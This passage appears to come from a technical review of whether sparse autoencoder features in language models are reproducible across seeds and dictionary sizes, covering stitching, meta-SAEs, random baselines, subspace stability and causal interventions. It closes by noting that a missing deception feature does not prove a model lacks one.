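Testing robustness requires changing the contrast or the number of components, which neither repeated runs nor measures of dependence do. The study of opioid receptors, for example, repeated its analysis with 2, 4, 6 and 9 components and compared the resulting brain maps with the original ones. Agreement between contrasts is informative because contrasts usually disagree when the sources are dependent. But it can't show that a component is a separate cause, since several contrasts can also agree on the line joining the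 means of two Gaussian clusters.

### Agreement between seeds

For SAEs, the simplest test of reproducibility is to retrain the same model with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

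By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 atoms, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their atoms. For SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Adding more seeds increased the share of atoms with a counterpart only slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and for more active atoms, and higher after longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

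An atom can be easy to interpret and still fail this test. One atom responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE objective. If so, the objective could still have a unique best dictionary that training fails to find.

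In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms, and estimated the probability that each atom would reappear in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This probability averaged about 0.75. Most atoms recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between.

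The unstable atoms fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their labels also described fragments of words more often, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them compared with 11.3% for stable atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random samples of each kind, using four times as many unstable atoms to make up for their lower firing rates. Removing the unstable atoms still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. So low agreement between seeds may exaggerate how much of the useful signal changes between runs.

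More data also improves agreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched atoms rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that more data would leave the atoms largely unchanged.

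### Stitching and meta-SAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). It tests completeness by stitching, which means moving atoms from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If an added atom reduces the reconstruction error, it must carry information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it increases the error, it probably duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents, and should replace the corresponding atoms instead of being added to them.

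Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity served as a guide. Among GPT-2 atoms, those with a cosine below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. An SAE with 1,536 atoms had 657 of these novel atoms compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher when this atom was active than when it was inactive, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

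Leask and colleagues moved step by step from an SAE with 768 atoms to one with 12,288 by adding novel atoms and then swapping similar ones. Both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average. The novel atoms show that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the atoms they do contain could still all be correct.

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE atoms are atomic by training a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms, called meta-atoms, and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It decomposed an atom for Albert Einstein into meta-atoms for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only the labels of an atom's meta-atoms, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct atom out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared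 with 20% for guessing.

The meta-atoms also resembled the atoms of an SAE of similar size trained directly on activations. This suggests that large SAEs combine features that smaller ones represent separately, for example by using a single "blue square" atom instead of separate "blue" and "square" atoms.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so meta-atoms usually leave part of an atom's direction unexplained. Even when a direction can be written as a sum of meta-atoms, the model may not build it from those parts. Atoms for two physicists will point in similar directions if the model treats the two people similarly, whether or not it has a separate variable for "scientist".

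### Evidence for stable atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a set of true atoms can exist even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K atoms with non-negative coefficients, that the atoms are far enough from linear dependence, and that every set of K atoms occurs with richly varying strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of this kind can use fewer than K atoms per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K atoms for some inputs.

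This conclusion doesn't apply to the blue-square example because colour and shape have fixed strengths there. If they varied independently, no single atom could reconstruct every blue square. Whether large SAEs should combine features may therefore depend partly on how much the features vary in strength.

A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to include every atom. If the number of active atoms is suitable and no feature always accompanies another, a nearly optimal dictionary of this kind recovers the atoms that are common enough relative to everything it leaves out. Larger dictionaries should keep these atoms and add rarer ones.

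Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 atoms had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15% and usually about 1%.

They also found cases where an atom for a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned at larger sizes. This stopped happening when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active atoms, which suggests that overly strict sparsity causes some feature splitting.

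These matches are good evidence that a change of size does not always produce an unrelated dictionary. They are weaker evidence for true atoms, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees. If four atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of one of them. Two evenly spaced tilings of the same circle, with at least four atoms each, would therefore match completely however each was rotated. A stricter threshold, or a test of whether matched atoms respond to exactly the same inputs, would better distinguish true atoms from arbitrary tilings.

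### Random baselines

Researchers often judge SAEs by indirect scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good scores show that an SAE has found the right atoms.

The first experiment used data generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 but explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43%, and three other types recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance and recovered mainly the most frequent features.

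Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines for real activations. The first froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and the second froze the encoder at its random starting values. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Causal editing measures whether changing an SAE's code alters one fact about a subject without altering others.

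| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for automatically generated labels, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The SAE with a frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE both scored 0.70 on detecting a concept from a single atom.

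The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests, and its high scores and low seed agreement are compatible with real learning. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. In thousands of dimensions, nearly every feature is almost perpendicular to a random start, so such an atom may have learned a great deal. If two soft-frozen SAEs with different seeds each assigned an atom to the same feature, the two atoms would have a cosine of only about 0.36 and count as different.

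The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing, but nearly as well at detecting concepts. A dictionary with tens of thousands of atoms will contain some that respond to almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

Another control replaces the language model instead of part of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Thomas Heap and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produce atoms that receive plausible automatic labels. An untrained transformer has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the words in the text, so an SAE can find atoms for words and word fragments. A good label for such an atom describes the text more than anything the model has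 learned.

### Atomic interpretable units

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should decide what atoms are for before choosing how to score them. Its goal is a set of "atomic interpretable units", which researchers can hold responsible in an explanation without dividing them further. Five criteria follow from this goal: no two atoms duplicate each other, the dictionary covers all the relevant concepts, each atom stands for one concept, every atom is used, and few atoms are active on any given input.

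Studies usually average over all atoms equally, which hides some violations because a few atoms account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most active atoms typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. In a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, those ten get only 0.06% of the weight in an unweighted average. When Zhang and Wang gave dominant atoms more weight, they found them systematically less interpretable and more redundant than the others. Sparser SAEs also tended to concentrate more activation in a few atoms, so stronger sparsity doesn't necessarily divide features more finely.

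Zhang and Wang use "atomic" in a weaker sense than Leask and colleagues. For them, a unit is atomic relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail, so two analysts could reasonably want different units. They also note that their criteria are not sufficient for causal use. An atom's share of the activation measures how large it is in the SAE's code, but a large component may have little or no effect on later layers, and a small one may have a strong effect.

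### Training for consistency

Some researchers treat disagreement between seeds as a problem to solve. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should prioritise consistency and report it routinely. They measure consistency by matching atoms across pairs of runs and averaging the similarity of the matched atoms. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs scored 0.80 on language-model activations, and atoms that matched more closely also had more similar labels.

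This result shows that SAEs don't have to be unstable. It doesn't directly contradict the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because it is an average and those are shares above a threshold. If 70% of atoms matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.33, the average would be 0.80.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each dictionary atom to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to one, which keeps every atom inside the data's convex hull. In tests on four vision models, ordinary SAEs changed considerably after small changes to the dataset, and the restriction reduced this instability. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed the data less well. The restriction doesn't determine which tiling of a circle centred on the origin is recovered, because averages of points on the circle can point in any direction.

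Dictionaries can agree perfectly without having learned their atoms from the data, for example if every run freezes its decoder at the same random values. Shared starting weights can also increase agreement unintentionally. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which probably explains some of the agreement that other researchers found between the SAEs of neighbouring layers. Consistency is therefore more convincing when the runs have different starting weights, and when the method also recovers known features in synthetic data.

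### What can stay fixed when atoms change

Two dictionaries may differ in their individual directions but still span the same subspace. In ICA, when sources are dependent within groups but independent between them, each group determines a subspace but not the axes within it. *A group model for stable multi-subject ICA on fMRI datasets* (2010) therefore uses one measure for whether two sets of brain maps span the same subspace and another for whether the maps match one to one, and two sets can score perfectly on the first but poorly on the second.

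Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern for SAEs. Their unstable atoms did not recur individually, but they spanned nearly the same subspace in different runs. In a synthetic test, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace of some true features but not the features themselves. However, the subspace in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. Agreement on such a large subspace is therefore much less informative than agreement on a plane would be.

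Bhalla and colleagues suggest that feature manifolds cause much of the instability, since many sets of atoms can describe the same curved surface equally well. This explanation is plausible, but a tiled circle can't explain the failures at a cosine of 0.7, because any two such tilings match at that threshold. The explanation works only if the manifolds have more dimensions or the dictionary has only two or three atoms for a plane. In those cases the manifold and the group of atoms that covers it may be canonical, even though the individual atoms aren't.

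Nested features leave a different object fixed. If feature B occurs only with feature A, Peng and colleagues point out that

z_A a_A + z_B a_B = (z_A + λz_B) a_A + z_B (a_B − λa_A)

where a_A and a_B are the atoms, z_A and z_B are their coefficients, and λ is any number. The data can't determine the direction of B's atom, since every λ gives the same sum. But for positive λ, both atoms fire on the same inputs as before. What stays fixed is the set of inputs on which each feature is active.

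This requires B to be stronger than A at least sometimes, which rules out negative λ. If both always have strength 1, an SAE can learn λ = −1. The coefficient of A's atom is then zero whenever B is present, which is feature absorption.

### What interventions add

Activation statistics describe what is present in a layer, but not how later layers use it. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends three tests. A feature is necessary if removing it removes its concept from the model's responses, sufficient if activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and specific if its effects match its concept.

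Passing the first two tests doesn't show that an atom is the variable the model uses. In the network whose output depends on s₁ + s₂, removing or adding s₁ changes the output, but this doesn't show that the network uses s₁ as a separate variable. A better experiment is to raise s₁ and lower s₂ by the same amount. The output doesn't change, so the network doesn't use s₁ and s₂ as separate variables.

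Interventions can also provide evidence for a group of atoms without providing evidence for any one of them. The causal editing test replaces a learned set of an SAE's coefficients, and that set can be large. Even random decoder directions can together span the subspace that needs changing, which may be why the frozen decoder still scored about 0.6. In the weekday experiments on Mistral, moving an activation around the circle changed the answer in the expected way, which is evidence that the model uses the angle, regardless of which atoms the analyst uses to describe it.

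Causal results can be more stable than dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physical equations. The atoms of SAEs with different seeds matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but the measured location of causally important information was stable across networks trained with different seeds.

One can also change the model so that it has to use the atoms. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) addresses the problem that atoms often overlap. If two unit atoms have a cosine of c, adding an amount δ of one also changes the measured amount of the other by cδ. Miller et al. trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap, inserted it into the middle of Gemma 2 2B and adapted the rest of the model around it, so that all information had to pass through the SAE.

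The penalty did not significantly reduce accuracy on school mathematics problems, and it made interventions on individual atoms more precise. In one example, replacing an atom for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" made the model write about Aquaman, and it still calculated the correct answer, 624. These atoms are more plausibly variables that the modified model uses, but the experiment doesn't show that the original model used the same ones.

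### Usefulness without uniqueness

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a universal list of the features the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. On this view, two dictionaries can both be useful while capturing different aspects of the same activations.

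A feature doesn't have to be canonical if someone can directly check that it is useful. If a feature helps detect spam in new messages, it doesn't matter whether another random seed would have produced a different one that works equally well. The same applies to steering a model, as long as the researcher measures the side effects.

This answer is weaker when the claim is about what a model does not contain. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. If no atom in the dictionary relates to deception, the model may lack the feature, or the SAE may have missed it. A miss is a real possibility, since 657 atoms appeared when a GPT-2 dictionary doubled in size, and some interpretable atoms appear with only one seed.
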